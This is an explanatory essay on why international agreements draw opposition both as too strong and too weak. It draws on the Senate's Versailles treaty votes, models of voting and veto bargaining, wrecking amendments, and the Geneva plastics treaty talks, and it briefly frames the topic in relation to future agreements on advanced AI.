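# Treaties opposed as both too strong and too weak, and what they imply for agreements on advanced AI

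## What is opposition from both sides?

Opposition from both sides occurs when some states reject an international text because it demands too much and others reject it because it demands too little. Negotiators have faced it in talks on climate, plastics, weapons and trade, and they may face it again over advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their expected successors. It also happens inside national legislatures, where the records are often better. One of the best-documented cases is the United States Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and 1920.

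### The Senate and the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles settled the peace between Germany and the Allies after the First World War. It opened with the Covenant, or founding charter, of the League of Nations, which President Woodrow Wilson had championed. Under the US Constitution, a president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators present agree. Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* describes three camps. Wilson's followers wanted the text unchanged. "Reservationists", some mild and some strong, were willing to join the League on conditions. A small group of "irreconcilables", led by William Borah of Idaho and Hiram Johnson of California, rejected the treaty outright.

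The conditions came from the Republican leader, Henry Cabot Lodge, who listed fourteen of them in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (1919). The most contested concerned Article 10 of the Covenant, in which members promised to preserve one another's territory and independence. Under Lodge's wording, the United States would have no such duty unless Congress voted for it in each case.

The Senate voted on the Treaty of Versailles three times on 19 November 1919, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*. It voted again on 19 March 1920, with a revised set of reservations. Nobody offered a version without reservations that day, according to *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch, 1920).

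| Vote | For | Against | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 |
| November 1919, with reservations, second attempt | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 |
| March 1920, with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 |

Only one Republican voted for the unreserved version in November, and Republicans cast most of the votes for Lodge's version, so few senators can have voted for both. Well over two thirds of the Senate therefore supported one version or the other that day, but neither came close to passing.

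The March vote was closer, falling seven votes short. The Congressional Record (1920) lists how each senator voted. About fourteen of the 35 senators who voted no appear on historians' lists of the irreconcilables. The other 21 or so were Democrats, most of them followers of Wilson. With 84 senators voting, it took 29 to block the treaty. Neither group had that many, so the treaty would have passed if either had changed sides.

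Their reasons had little in common. Joseph Robinson, a Democrat, told the Senate in November that he would vote no "for reasons very different from those asserted by the senator from Pennsylvania", the irreconcilable Philander Knox. Robinson thought that the reservation on Article 10 destroyed the most important promise in the Covenant. Wilson had written to his supporters the day before that Lodge's version amounted to "nullification of the treaty". Borah opposed the same version because it kept too much of the League. It did not change Article 11, which let the League act on any threat of war. He argued that Congress would keep a technical right to refuse troops but would never dare to use it once an American representative in the League's Council had voted for action.

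Hoke Smith of Georgia, a Democrat who voted for the reservations, defended what he called the "middle ground" in the March debate in the Congressional Record. He said that he could not understand how anyone who believed in the Covenant could hesitate to support that position. For a friend of the League, the treaty with reservations was surely better than nothing, since members would still have to submit disputes to arbitration or inquiry and would still face a trade boycott if they went to war in breach of the rules.

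Senate procedure made the conflict more likely. GPO's *Treaties*, a guide to Senate practice from the US government's printer, explains that amendments and motions on a treaty need only a simple majority, while the final resolution of ratification needs two thirds. A majority could therefore add conditions to the resolution that a minority large enough to block the treaty would refuse to accept.

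### How a text becomes binding

An international treaty passes through four stages, and a state can object at any of them. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes its wording but binds nobody. Governments then sign it. A signature usually signals that a state intends to join, and it obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. A state then consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, commonly after a vote in its legislature. Finally, the treaty enters into force and begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The treaty normally sets the condition for this, such as a minimum number of ratifications.

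The Senate's refusal to ratify the treaty did not stop the treaty from taking effect. According to Origins, the League's Council first met in Paris in January 1920, with an empty seat for the United States.

Adoption is different because a refusal at that stage can leave every state without a text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), an international conference adopts a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Many conferences choose consensus, which means they adopt a text only if no state formally objects. Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity, since a state that dislikes the text can let it through by staying silent. But it is much easier to block than a two-thirds vote, because one state that finds the text too strong or too weak can stop its adoption alone, whereas Borah's group needed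 Wilson's followers to defeat the treaty.

(Lodge's own conditions show how much the treatment of silence can matter. In November he required three of the four principal Allied powers to accept the reservations in writing, which Robinson called a device to make ratification impracticable. By March the resolution counted their failure to object as acceptance.)

The texts that come out of such procedures can be compared by their depth and participation. Depth is how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. A treaty that only obliges its members to continue their existing policies has almost no depth, however stern its language. Participation is how many states join and how much of the problem they account for. Lodge's reservation on Article 10 would have traded depth for participation by bringing the United States into the League with a shallower commitment.

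A state also has to compare the text with its no-agreement outcome, which is what it expects to happen if the text fails. Parties can have quite different expectations, even when they oppose the same text. Borah and Wilson both advised voting no, but they expected opposite things to follow. In an October 1919 article reprinted in Sunday Magazine's *If the Treaty is Rejected*, Borah predicted that rejection would free the United States from any duty to take part in European affairs. In his November letter, Wilson looked forward to a further vote on "a genuine resolution of ratification".

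### A simple model, and the state it cannot explain

Political scientists often picture the possible outcomes of a treaty negotiation as points on a line. Suppose 0 stands for no international rules on a problem and 10 for the strictest rules anyone proposes. Each state has a preferred point and likes other points less the farther they are from it. It accepts a text that is closer to its preferred point than the no-agreement outcome is.

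If the no-agreement outcome is at 1 and the text is at 4, the halfway point is 2.5. Every state whose preferred point is above 2.5 should accept the text, and every state whose preferred point is below 2.5 should refuse it.

| State's preferred point | Distance to no agreement (1) | Distance to text (4) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | refuses |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | refuses |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | accepts |
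| 6 | 5 | 2 | accepts |
| 9 | 8 | 5 | accepts |

The model accounts well for the "too strong" objector. A state at 2 wants slightly more regulation than it would get without a treaty, but the treaty exceeds what it wants by more than the present situation falls short. A government in this position can sincerely say that it supports the treaty's aim but opposes the treaty.

The opposition of the state at 9 is puzzling. The text leaves it 5 points from what it wants and failure leaves it 8 points away, so it should sign. In a common variant of the model, where a state's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, it should even be the most eager to sign. The gain from the text for a state at point x is then (x − 1)² − (x − 4)² = 6x − 15. This is zero at 2.5 and rises steadily with x, reaching 9 for a state at 4 and 39 for a state at 9.

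By the same arithmetic, negotiators who weaken a text can gain states and never lose any, provided the text stays stronger than no agreement. Raising the text from 4 to 6 moves the dividing line from 2.5 to 3.5 and loses the states in between. Lowering it from 4 to 2 moves the line to 1.5 and gains some. The arithmetic leaves no room for a state to reject a text as too weak, but Wilson's followers did so, and the treaty failed as a result.

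A state that wants a strong treaty must have some further reason to refuse a weak one. It may, for example, expect a better text later or fear that a weak treaty will block one.

### What happens when opposites vote alike

A similar puzzle arises in statistics, when researchers estimate how left-wing or right-wing legislators are from their voting records, mostly by looking at who votes with whom. *Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) shows that the usual methods assume what it calls monotonicity, meaning that the probability of a yes vote only rises or only falls as one moves from left to right. This assumption follows from the model above. If legislators compare a proposal with the status quo, and their dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, then their gain from the proposal also only rises or only falls from left to right, as 6x − 15 does.

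When legislators at both ends of the ideological range vote no, these methods may wrongly treat the vote as unrelated to ideology, because no single line separates the yes votes from the no votes, or they may place a legislator too close to the opposite end. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat on the left of her party, often voted against her colleagues' bills because they did not go far enough, while Republicans voted against the same bills because they went too far. As a result, one widely used method ranked her among the most conservative Democrats in the House.

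Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use a model that psychometricians first built for survey questions. It supposes four hidden answers behind every yes or no: a person can agree from below, agree from above, disagree from below or disagree from above. The two agreements add up to the visible yes, and the two disagreements to the visible no. With the parameter values from one of the paper's illustrations, and d standing for a person's position minus the proposal's, the probability of a yes works out as

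P(yes) = A / (A + R), where A = e^(1 + d/2) + e^(1 − d/2) and R = e^(3d/2) + e^(−3d/2).

For the text at 4, the curve gives a probability of support of 0.73 for a state exactly at 4, 0.29 for a state at 2 or 6, and 0.02 for the state at 9. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has fitted the curve to treaty negotiations. Still, support is highest near the text and falls on both sides, a pattern the simple model cannot produce.

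Duck-Mayr and Montgomery then tried the method on real votes. For the US Supreme Court, they used the 203 non-unanimous cases between Elena Kagan's arrival and Antonin Scalia's death. In 45 of them (22%), there was more than one dissent, which suggests that the justices on the losing side may have had different reasons. An earlier draft gives an unusually clear example, *Paroline v. United States* (2014), which concerned how much a man convicted of possessing abuse images owed to a victim whose images many others had also shared. The majority said that he owed part of her losses. Justice Sotomayor dissented because she thought he should owe all of them, while Chief Justice Roberts and two colleagues dissented because they thought he should owe nothing.

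By one estimate, support peaked in the middle, or otherwise failed to rise or fall steadily from left to right, on nearly 17% of the 846 roll calls studied in the House of 2019 to 2021. Across seven Congresses and both chambers, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. The method also placed Ocasio-Cortez and three allies at the left end of the House, where observers would expect them.

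The model could mistake a separate issue for disagreement from both ends. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery tested for this by simulating votes that depended on two separate issues, with no two-sided opposition, and their estimates matched those of a standard two-issue model almost perfectly. They concede that a second factor could still be mistaken for two-sided opposition if it correlated with extremity, for example if legislators at both ends were less loyal to their parties. The model also improved the fit for the Court only modestly. These limits don't undermine the basic finding that opposites often vote together, because written dissents and public statements show it directly.

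The larger limitation is that the four-answer model describes the behaviour without explaining it. Its formula includes the distance to the proposal but not the status quo, so it cannot account for why the legislator at 9 would prefer the proposal to fail. The paper calls the literature on that question unsettled. It mentions voting in the United Nations only as a future application, so its percentages don't measure how common two-sided opposition is among states. The need for caution about evidence does carry over to states, because a list of those that voted no or failed to ratify does not show which wanted more and which wanted less. The only way to find out is to read what they said.

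### Three patterns

Several different situations produce the same complaint that a text is both too strong and too weak.

Sometimes two blocs reject the same text at once, as happened in the Senate in March 1920. On the 0 to 10 line, the states at 2 and 9 both refuse a text at 4, and moving the text towards either state moves it away from the other. The blocs can defeat the text without coordinating if they have enough votes between them or, under a consensus rule, if a single state in either bloc objects.

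In other cases, negotiators weaken a text to win one bloc and then lose the other. Suppose the ambitious state, at 9, would have accepted 4 but nothing lower. The talks bring the text down to 2, so the reluctant state at 2 joins and the ambitious one leaves. In the Senate, the reservations likewise brought in most Republicans but drove away Wilson's followers. Recognising this pattern requires comparing successive drafts, because only one side refuses in the final vote, which makes it look like the sole obstacle.

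A single state can also make both complaints. It may say that a treaty requires too much of its own industry and too little of its rival's. Suppose it wants the strictness of its own duties set at 2 and its rival's at 8. It can then consistently call a treaty that sets both at 4 too strong and too weak. Its position can't be shown on a single line, because it cares about two quantities. Raising or lowering the shared number eases one complaint and worsens the other. Separate numbers for the two countries could ease both, although the rival may well want them reversed.

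## Why would a state reject rules it finds too weak?

A state at 9 on the 0-to-10 line has reason to refuse a text at 4 only if the choice affects something beyond the present rules, such as what the next round of talks can achieve, who pays, or how its voters see the government. Most of the research below is about legislatures, mainly the US Congress, so applying it to states requires some care.

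### Reasons to refuse

A state may reject weak rules because it hopes to get stronger ones later. It may expect an election to remove the main opponent of strict rules, or a disaster to change minds. *Strategic Disagreement*, Gilmour's 1995 book about stalemate in American politics, examines politicians who prefer disagreement to compromise. Some think that accepting part of what they want now will make the rest harder to get. Others worry about betraying loyal supporters, or about losing an issue that would help them at the next election.

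The worry about the half loaf is the fear of lock-in, which is different from hope. A state can think a strong text likely in five years without believing that a weak one would get in its way. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, give an example from 2009, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits. TheClean.org, a coalition campaigning for renewable energy, opposed the bill. It feared that the public would take the signing ceremony as proof that the problem was solved, and that nobody could then mobilise people for the later steps. (The bill died in the Senate, and Congress has not passed a national cap since.)

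A state may also reject a text because it does harm on a second issue. Suppose a poor state gains 3 points when the rules move from 1 to 4 but loses 4 points because it must pay for its own compliance. It will refuse, and may well call the text too weak, but stricter rules would not help it and might raise its costs. Something similar happened in the US House over a 2019 spending bill. Republicans attacked the bill for spending too much on domestic programmes. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery report that Rashida Tlaib, on the left of the Democratic Party, opposed it partly because it gave $733 billion to the military.

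Some states reject weak rules because the rules would legitimise what they want to ban. Rules on how to use a weapon, for example, imply that using it is acceptable, so a state that wants a ban may think them worse than nothing. Buisseret and Bernhardt retell a similar case from Mississippi, where local authorities had closed a Black community's segregated school. Derrick Bell, a lawyer for the civil rights organisation NAACP, told the residents that the NAACP would not help them merely to reopen it, but would support a lawsuit for full desegregation, and they filed one.

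Finally, a state may reject rules to impress an audience at home. In 2017 Andy Biggs, a Republican congressman from Arizona, joined every Democrat in opposing his party's bill to replace the Affordable Care Act, because it fell short of the full repeal he had promised. The House passed the bill without him, so keeping his promise did not change the outcome. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery mention two theories that could each explain his vote. In one, legislators like Biggs rebel to mark themselves out as ideologues, and in the other they simply vote against what they dislike.

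A refusal need not be final, either. *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2025) models two players who both want reform but prefer different versions of it. Each can use hardball tactics to block an outcome it dislikes, but they then risk failing to coordinate at all. A state that calls a draft too weak halfway through the talks may be using such tactics.

### Stepping back to leap forward

Buisseret and Bernhardt give the most exact account of how a weak agreement can obstruct a strong one. Their model has two dates. At each date, a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a "veto player", whose consent it needs. Whatever is in force after the first date becomes the status quo at the second. Between the two dates, an election may replace the proposer or the veto player.

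As in the simple model, the veto player judges offers by their distance from its preferred point. The proposer can therefore push policy as far beyond that point as the status quo falls short of it. If the status quo is at s and the preferred point is at v, the strongest offer the veto player will accept is 2v − s, so the proposer can get more when the status quo is worse for the veto player.

Suppose that the ambitious state at 9 makes the proposals and needs the consent of a reluctant state at 2.5. Having no agreement counts as 1, so the strongest text the ambitious state can get is 2 × 2.5 − 1 = 4. Now suppose that a new government will soon move the reluctant state to 5. If there is still no agreement, that government will accept anything up to 2 × 5 − 1 = 9, which is what the ambitious state wants. If the text at 4 is already in force, the new government will accept nothing stricter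 than 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, because the weak text is already much closer to what it wants than no agreement was.

If the ambitious state refuses, it is 8 points from its goal in the first period and 0 in the second, compared with 5 and then 3 if it accepts. The totals are equal, so refusing is better for the state if the second period counts for more than the first, for instance because it lasts longer. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of distance, as Buisseret and Bernhardt assume, the second period has to count more than four times as much as the first. Both results assume that the change of government is certain.

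Their general result depends on similar conditions. A reformer gains from "stepping back", meaning asking for less now, when reformers will probably hold the power to propose and the next veto player will probably want more change than the current one. If the reformer expects deadlock instead, it should accept the change it can get now.

Opponents of reform can make the same calculation in reverse. If their prospects look bad enough, they should "step forward to keep back", conceding a little now to prevent a larger reform later. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that an opponent may then propose more reform than a supporter would. They think this helps explain why a Conservative government gave many working-class British men the vote in 1867. One historian they cite says the act postponed further reform for nearly twenty years.

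The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, is their fullest example. In 1958 a Conservative government opened it to women and to members who had not inherited a title. Hugh Gaitskell, the Labour leader, objected that the bill gave the Lords "a cloak of respectability" while changing nothing real. In 1969 a Labour government tried to restrict the hereditary members' votes, and left-wing Labour members who wanted outright abolition helped defeat the bill. Andrew Tyrie, a Conservative member of Parliament, later wrote that the earlier reforms had protected the Lords from abolition, which suggests that Gaitskell had been right to worry. But the abolitionists gained little by defeating the 1969 bill. Parliament did not remove most of the hereditary members until thirty years later, and the House of Lords still exists.

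These examples were chosen to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. Waiting is also less attractive in treaty talks than in the model, because under a consensus rule any reluctant state can block a text. A change of government in one of them may therefore achieve nothing. If a strong text needs three reluctant governments to change their minds, and each independently has an even chance of doing so, the chance that all three will is one in eight.

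### A two-period example

How likely must a strong text be before it makes sense to refuse a weak one? Suppose that, in each of two periods, an ambitious state values a weak text at 2, a strong text at 10, and no text at 0, and that the second period counts 0.9 as much as the first. If the state accepts the weak text, there is a chance r that the parties strengthen it for the second period. If it refuses, it gets nothing in the first period and has a chance p of getting the strong text in the second.

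Accepting is worth 2 + 0.9 × [10r + 2(1 − r)] = 3.8 + 7.2r.

Refusing is worth 0.9 × 10p = 9p.

Refusal is therefore the better choice only if p is greater than about 0.42 + 0.8r. With r at 0.1, p must exceed about 0.50, and with r at 0.4, about 0.74. Even if the weak text is completely locked in (r = 0), refusal needs about a 42% chance of success. Fear of lock-in alone therefore does not justify refusing, because the state must also have a good chance of getting the strong text by waiting.

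The answer depends on how much the second period counts. If it stands for several decades and counts nine times as much as the first, the threshold with r at 0.1 falls from 0.50 to about 0.30. The answer also assumes that the weak text is better than nothing. If the text legitimises a practice the state wants to ban, and so is worth −1 per period, then with r at 0.1 the state should refuse even if it has no chance of getting anything better.

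A believable route to strengthening the agreement can, however, change an ordinary "too weak" objector's decision. A state that puts p at 0.6 refuses when r is 0.1 and accepts when r is 0.4, although the first-period duties are the same. Such a state would want to know how often weak agreements have grown stronger.

States that find the treaty too strong can also take the same clause into account. Suppose a reluctant state gains 1 per period under the weak text and loses 5 per period under the strong one. Suppose also that a later strengthening would bind the state, but that it could stay out of any new treaty if the present talks fail. Accepting is then worth 1 + 0.9 × [(1 − r) − 5r] = 1.9 − 5.4r to the state, and refusing is worth 0.

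| Chance of strengthening (r) | Ambitious state: accept / refuse | Reluctant state: accept / refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.52 / 5.40 | 1.36 / 0 | ambitious state refuses |
| 0.3 | 5.96 / 5.40 | 0.28 / 0 | both accept |
| 0.4 | 6.68 / 5.40 | −0.26 / 0 | reluctant state refuses |

With these numbers, both states accept if r is between about 0.22 and 0.35. If the ambitious state were more confident, it would need a higher r, and if it put p above about 0.70, no value of r would satisfy both states. Buisseret and Bernhardt reach a compatible result, in which a veto player that thinks ahead may reject an offer that a short-sighted one would accept.

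The two sides may also disagree about the value of r. If the ambitious state thinks a vague promise of review has a 10% chance of leading to stronger rules, and the reluctant state thinks the chance is 40%, both refuse the treaty because of that clause. If their estimates were swapped, both would sign.

Whether the reluctant state accepts also depends on what it expects if talks fail. If it shared the ambitious state's belief that failure brings a 60% chance of a strong text, and could not escape that text, refusing would be worth −2.7 to it. It would then accept even with r at 0.4. The British Conservatives made a similar choice when they conceded reform early. The ambitious side can therefore do as much to win over reluctant states by making the alternative to agreement look worse as by adjusting the clause.

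### Telling the reasons apart

A government that objects to a text as too weak will seldom admit that it is doing so to impress voters. But governments with different reasons for objecting are likely to respond differently when the offer changes.

| Reason for refusing | What should change the state's mind |
|---|---|
| Hope of a stronger text | Bad news about the next round, such as an opponent's re-election |
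| Fear of lock-in | A credible procedure for strengthening, or an expiry date |
| Harm on a second issue | Money or a different division of duties, with the rules unchanged |
| Refusal to legitimise a practice | Removal of the clause that permits it, even if the text then covers less |
| Display at home | The knowledge that its own objection would sink the text |

The last row applies only if the state privately prefers the text to no agreement. Under a consensus rule, such a state can denounce the text in a speech and still let it pass by staying silent when it is adopted. A state that blocks a text on its own is probably not objecting just for show. By contrast, when ambitious states rejected a draft plastics treaty in 2025, other states had already refused it as too strong, so the ambitious states' objections alone did not decide the outcome.

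In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour used a test of this kind to study why Congress passes bills that the president then vetoes. Congress may have misjudged what the president would sign, or it may have wanted a veto to embarrass him. Gilmour used news reports to check whether observers already expected a veto when Congress passed each bill. He covered vetoed bills from six Congresses controlled by the party that did not hold the presidency. Excluding minor bills, 30 vetoes were "sure" in advance, the president had threatened another 17, and 13 were uncertain. By his count, about 60% of the bills had no reasonable chance of becoming law.

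To check whether the reports were reliable, Gilmour looked at 86 fairly important bills that became law. Reporters had not called a veto certain for any of them, and only one had passed under a veto threat. If everyone knew that a bill would fail, Congress did not pass it by mistake, but Gilmour cautions that Congress may still have had some motive other than display.

In treaty talks, it is also useful to ask whether a state expected the text to fail anyway when it announced that it wanted more. If so, the state gave up nothing by demanding more, and the demand is little evidence of whether it would have refused a weak text that could pass.

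### Demands that others will refuse

A state that wants no treaty can object that the text is too strong. It can also support demands for a stronger text, knowing that other states will reject it, which lets it avoid refusing the treaty itself.

Political scientists call the legislative version a "killer" or wrecking amendment. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) classifies an amendment as a killer only if the original bill would have passed, a majority prefers the amended bill to the original, and the amended bill loses to the status quo.

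This can happen with only three voters deciding by majority. A moderate wants the original text but would rather have no treaty than a stronger one. An ambitious voter wants the stronger text but would settle for the original. A wrecker wants no treaty. The wrecker votes with the ambitious voter to strengthen the text, then with the moderate to reject it.

The ambitious voter can prevent this by voting against the stronger text in the first round, since the original then passes. The tactic should therefore fail whenever that voter anticipates it. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that it mostly succeeds when the amendment adds a second issue on which legislators are afraid to vote tactically, because their constituents would see the vote only as a betrayal.

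Their clearest case is from 1956, when the House was considering a bill to fund school construction. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment denying the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. Members who supported civil rights could hardly explain a vote against it. The House adopted the amendment by 225 to 192, then rejected the bill by 224 to 194. Scholars have long disputed whether the bill would have passed without the amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins think it would have, because party leaders' private counts show that enough southern Democrats were inclined to vote yes.

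Amendments rarely defeat a bill that would otherwise have passed. Between 1953 and 2004, the U.S. House rejected 134 measures on final passage, 26 of which it had first amended by recorded vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins compared the voting coalitions on each amendment and each final vote, which left eight possible cases. After they read contemporary accounts of the debates, at most five still appeared to be cases where an amendment caused the defeat.

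Even in those five cases, the sponsors may not have meant to defeat the bill. In 1983 the House amended a spending bill to ban most abortion coverage in government employees' health insurance. Liberal Democrats abandoned the bill and it failed, but the sponsors probably wanted the ban for its own sake. The count also leaves out any bill that leaders kept off the floor because they feared a wrecking amendment.

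The Senate's treaty procedures may be easier to exploit than those of the House, which both amends and passes bills by simple majority. The Senate needs two thirds to approve a treaty but only a simple majority to amend it, so opponents can defeat a treaty by strengthening it, without bringing in a second issue. Suppose 70 of 100 voters would support a text of strength 4 and 60 would support one of strength 6. Only 45 prefer the stronger text, but if six of the 30 who oppose both versions vote with them, it wins by 51 to 49. It then gets 60 votes on the final ballot, short of the 67 it needs, although the original would have passed with 70.

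Under a consensus rule, a state that wants a treaty to fail can demand stronger rules without needing a majority to support them. It only has to keep pressing the demand until time runs out. Since it could block the text openly, it makes the demand mainly to hide its motive, and those who sincerely want strong rules unintentionally help it do so.

The surest way to test whether a state sincerely wants stronger rules is to grant its demand. A sincere state should accept the text once it contains those rules, while a state trying to block the treaty will find another objection. Granting the demand can be risky, however, because states that found the original text only just acceptable may leave before anyone learns whether the demand was sincere.

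## What happened in climate and plastics talks?

Negotiators on a global plastics treaty came close to running this test in Geneva in August 2025. Their chair offered a draft that many states called far too weak, then a somewhat stronger one a day and a half later. Many of the states that had demanded more became willing to work from the new draft, which suggests they had meant what they said. States that wanted less became more hostile, and the talks ended the same morning without a treaty.

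### Two drafts in Geneva

The UN Environment Assembly launched the plastics talks in March 2022 with a resolution calling for a binding treaty on the "full life cycle" of plastic. Governments have argued ever since about whether that includes production. About 100 countries want to limit production, according to The Irish Times' *UN talks fail to get agreement for treaty on plastic pollution* (2025), and many also want controls on the toxic chemicals used in plastics. A smaller group that includes Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran wants a treaty about managing waste. The United States, the world's second-largest plastics producer, visibly aligned itself with that group in 2025, according to Dialogue Earth's *After Geneva, how can the world salvage a plastics deal?*

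An earlier round in Busan, South Korea, which was meant to be the last, had failed in December 2024. The fullest account of the Geneva round is Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025). In the first week, delegates added so many brackets, which mark disputed wording, that one official called the result a "Christmas tree" text. On 13 August, with less than two days left, the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, put this draft aside and circulated his own.

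Vayas Valdivieso left the hardest disputes out of his draft treaty. It had no article on production or on scope, meaning the range of things the treaty would govern. It did not define plastic or use the word "chemicals", as Anderson reported in *‘A Mockery’* (2025), and it left most measures to each government's discretion. In a covering letter, he called it a "thoughtfully balanced framework" (Vayas Valdivieso, 2025).

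That evening, Colombia told the other delegations it would not accept the text even as a basis for negotiation, because the text lacked ambition and global obligations. Newsday reported that Mexico, Chile, Ghana, Canada, Norway, the United Kingdom, the European Union and the small island states were among those that agreed. Kenya's delegation said the text had no "demonstrable value" for ending plastic pollution, and Panama's called it "repulsive". Camila Zepeda, who led Mexico's delegation, later described it to Dialogue Earth as "an empty shell" that would only have required governments to report on voluntary national measures.

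States that wanted a weaker treaty also objected. Anderson reported that the United States complained the text crossed seven red lines, and that Saudi Arabia opposed several clauses while calling the text a "milestone". According to TRT World's *Plastic pollution treaty talks in turmoil as nations reject draft* (2025), the oil producers complained that the text went too far and failed to narrow the treaty's scope.

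The draft imposed so few immediate duties that these can hardly have gone too far. The oil producers' complaint makes more sense if they were thinking about later rounds. The draft did not limit production, but it did not rule limits out, so the treaty's members could have taken them up later.

The next day a small group of countries, led by Chile and Japan, looked for a package deal on production, finance, plastic products and decision-making. Vayas issued his second draft at 00:48 on 15 August. According to *Updated Chair's Text (August 15)* by IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic pollution, the draft restored references to health, science and national measures on harmful chemicals. The preamble now recognised that current levels of plastic production were unsustainable. But most of the duties were still voluntary, and GAIA (2025), an alliance of groups opposed to waste incineration,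 called the draft "barely an improvement".

Many governments viewed the second draft more favorably than the campaigners did. Norway called it "more balanced". South Korea, Senegal, Uruguay and the African Group said they could work from it, and the EU, which had hoped for more, said that "the perfect cannot be the enemy of the good". Kuwait, speaking for a group of "like-minded" countries, complained that states which had rejected the texts were now accepting them. Bahrain said the second draft had multiplied the red lines in the first. Nigeria objected that it included global caps on production, while GAIA objected that it had no production controls. Other accounts of the draft fit GAIA's description better, but the disagreement shows how differently two readers could interpret the same wording.

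This was mostly the first of the three patterns, in which two blocs refuse one text.

The ambitious states refused for different reasons, and not all of them insisted on a production limit. Delegates from Fiji, Norway and Mexico told Dialogue Earth in the last two days of the talks that they might give up the limit in return for stronger rules on chemicals and problem products. Dennis Clare, a negotiator for Micronesia, objected partly over money, saying that a waste treaty without clear funding would put the whole burden on countries that clean up other people's plastic. Other delegates told Earth Negotiations Bulletin that a clause merely noting each country's freedom to act would "entrench the status quo for decades to come".

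### The missing voting rule

The talks involved two disputes about voting. The first was over whether the negotiating committee could vote when it cannot reach consensus. Draft rule 38.1 would let it do so, but a group of oil producers rejected the rule in Paris in 2023, and it has since stayed in brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. Dialogue Earth compares this with the UN climate talks, where oil states blocked a voting rule in the 1990s.

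A vote might not have produced a strong treaty anyway. Such votes usually require a two-thirds majority. If all 183 states in Geneva had voted, that would have meant 122 votes, but only 103 states supported a proposal to reduce production. If abstentions did not count, 103 votes would have been enough only if no more than 51 states voted against. Even if the committee had adopted a treaty over the objections of the United States and Saudi Arabia, neither would have had to join it.

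The second dispute was about how the treaty's members would make decisions once it was in force. One proposal would have let them settle substantive questions by a two-thirds vote. More than 120 countries supported a voting clause, according to Christina Dixon of the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. She thought some of them might drop a production target now if they knew they could adopt one later.

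In the two-period example, a voting clause of this kind would raise r, the chance of later strengthening, and a clause excluding production from the treaty's scope would lower it. So the two sides could have agreed on every duty in the draft and still been far from agreeing on the treaty.

Because there was no vote, delegates disagreed about whether they had rejected the drafts. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted the meeting's report to record a rejection. Uruguay, India, Kenya and Switzerland said the drafts had only failed to win consensus. The distinction mattered because a rejected draft would be a poor starting point for the next round. Vayas attached neither draft to the report.

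### After Geneva

Vayas gave up the chair, and the post was empty for four months until the committee elected Julio Cordano of Chile in February 2026, according to Eco-Business' *Chile’s Julio Cordano elected chair of UN plastic pollution treaty talks*. Heads of delegation met in Nairobi from 30 June to 3 July. Cordano called the meeting the first opportunity for substantive discussion since Geneva, in a letter summarised by IISD (2026).

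In August he published an "Aid to Negotiations", an informal document laid out like a draft treaty. Premium Beauty News (2026) reported that the marine biologist Richard Thompson, who coined the term microplastics, found it extremely similar to the text that states had rejected a year earlier, and "if anything" slightly weaker. The Environmental Investigation Agency makes much the same complaint in *New Global Plastics Treaty ‘Aid To Negotiations’ risks watering down ambition* (2026).

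Some of the changes affected how the treaty could grow. Amy Youngman, a lawyer at the agency, said in Packaging Insights' *New UN Global Plastics Treaty document omits accountability mechanisms, NGO warns* that Cordano had removed the word "monitoring" throughout. He had also removed a requirement for members to consider evaluations of the treaty and act on them. The sentence calling current production unsustainable was now in brackets.

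Cordano revised the document in late November and added an article on scope. According to *A Gut Punch*, a statement from the American environmental group Ocean Conservancy, the article provides that the treaty "does not apply to hydrocarbons and their derivatives". It also excludes the production of plastic polymers in primary forms, the raw material for plastic products. In that second exclusion, the phrases "levels of", before "production", and "monomers and", before "plastic polymers", are in brackets. Monomers are the chemicals that manufacturers join together to make polymers.

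| Bracketed words that negotiators keep | What the treaty would not cover |
|---|---|
| Both phrases | How much monomer and polymer countries produce |
| "levels of" only | How much polymer countries produce |
| "monomers and" only | Any aspect of producing monomers or polymers |
| Neither | Any aspect of producing polymers |

All four versions rule out a cap on the production of new plastic. The first two might still allow rules on how factories make it or which chemicals they use.

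Read literally, the phrase about hydrocarbons would exclude most plastic from the plastics treaty, because most plastic is made from oil and gas. Cordano told the Associated Press that plastic products "are not derivatives from hydrocarbons in this concept", as KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits* reports. If negotiators keep the phrase, they would be wise to write his interpretation into the treaty, because a government could later use the literal reading to avoid a duty.

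The demand for this exclusion dates back to at least November 2024, when Vayas circulated a paper in Busan that listed it as one option and having no article on scope as another. Rinnovabili (2024) reproduces the paper. The revised document also has an optional clause allowing any measure that a country considers necessary for its national security. The United States had pressed for language on national security, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Alexandra Harrington, an expert in international law, told the newspaper that the American proposal went far beyond the narrow military exemptions in some environmental treaties.

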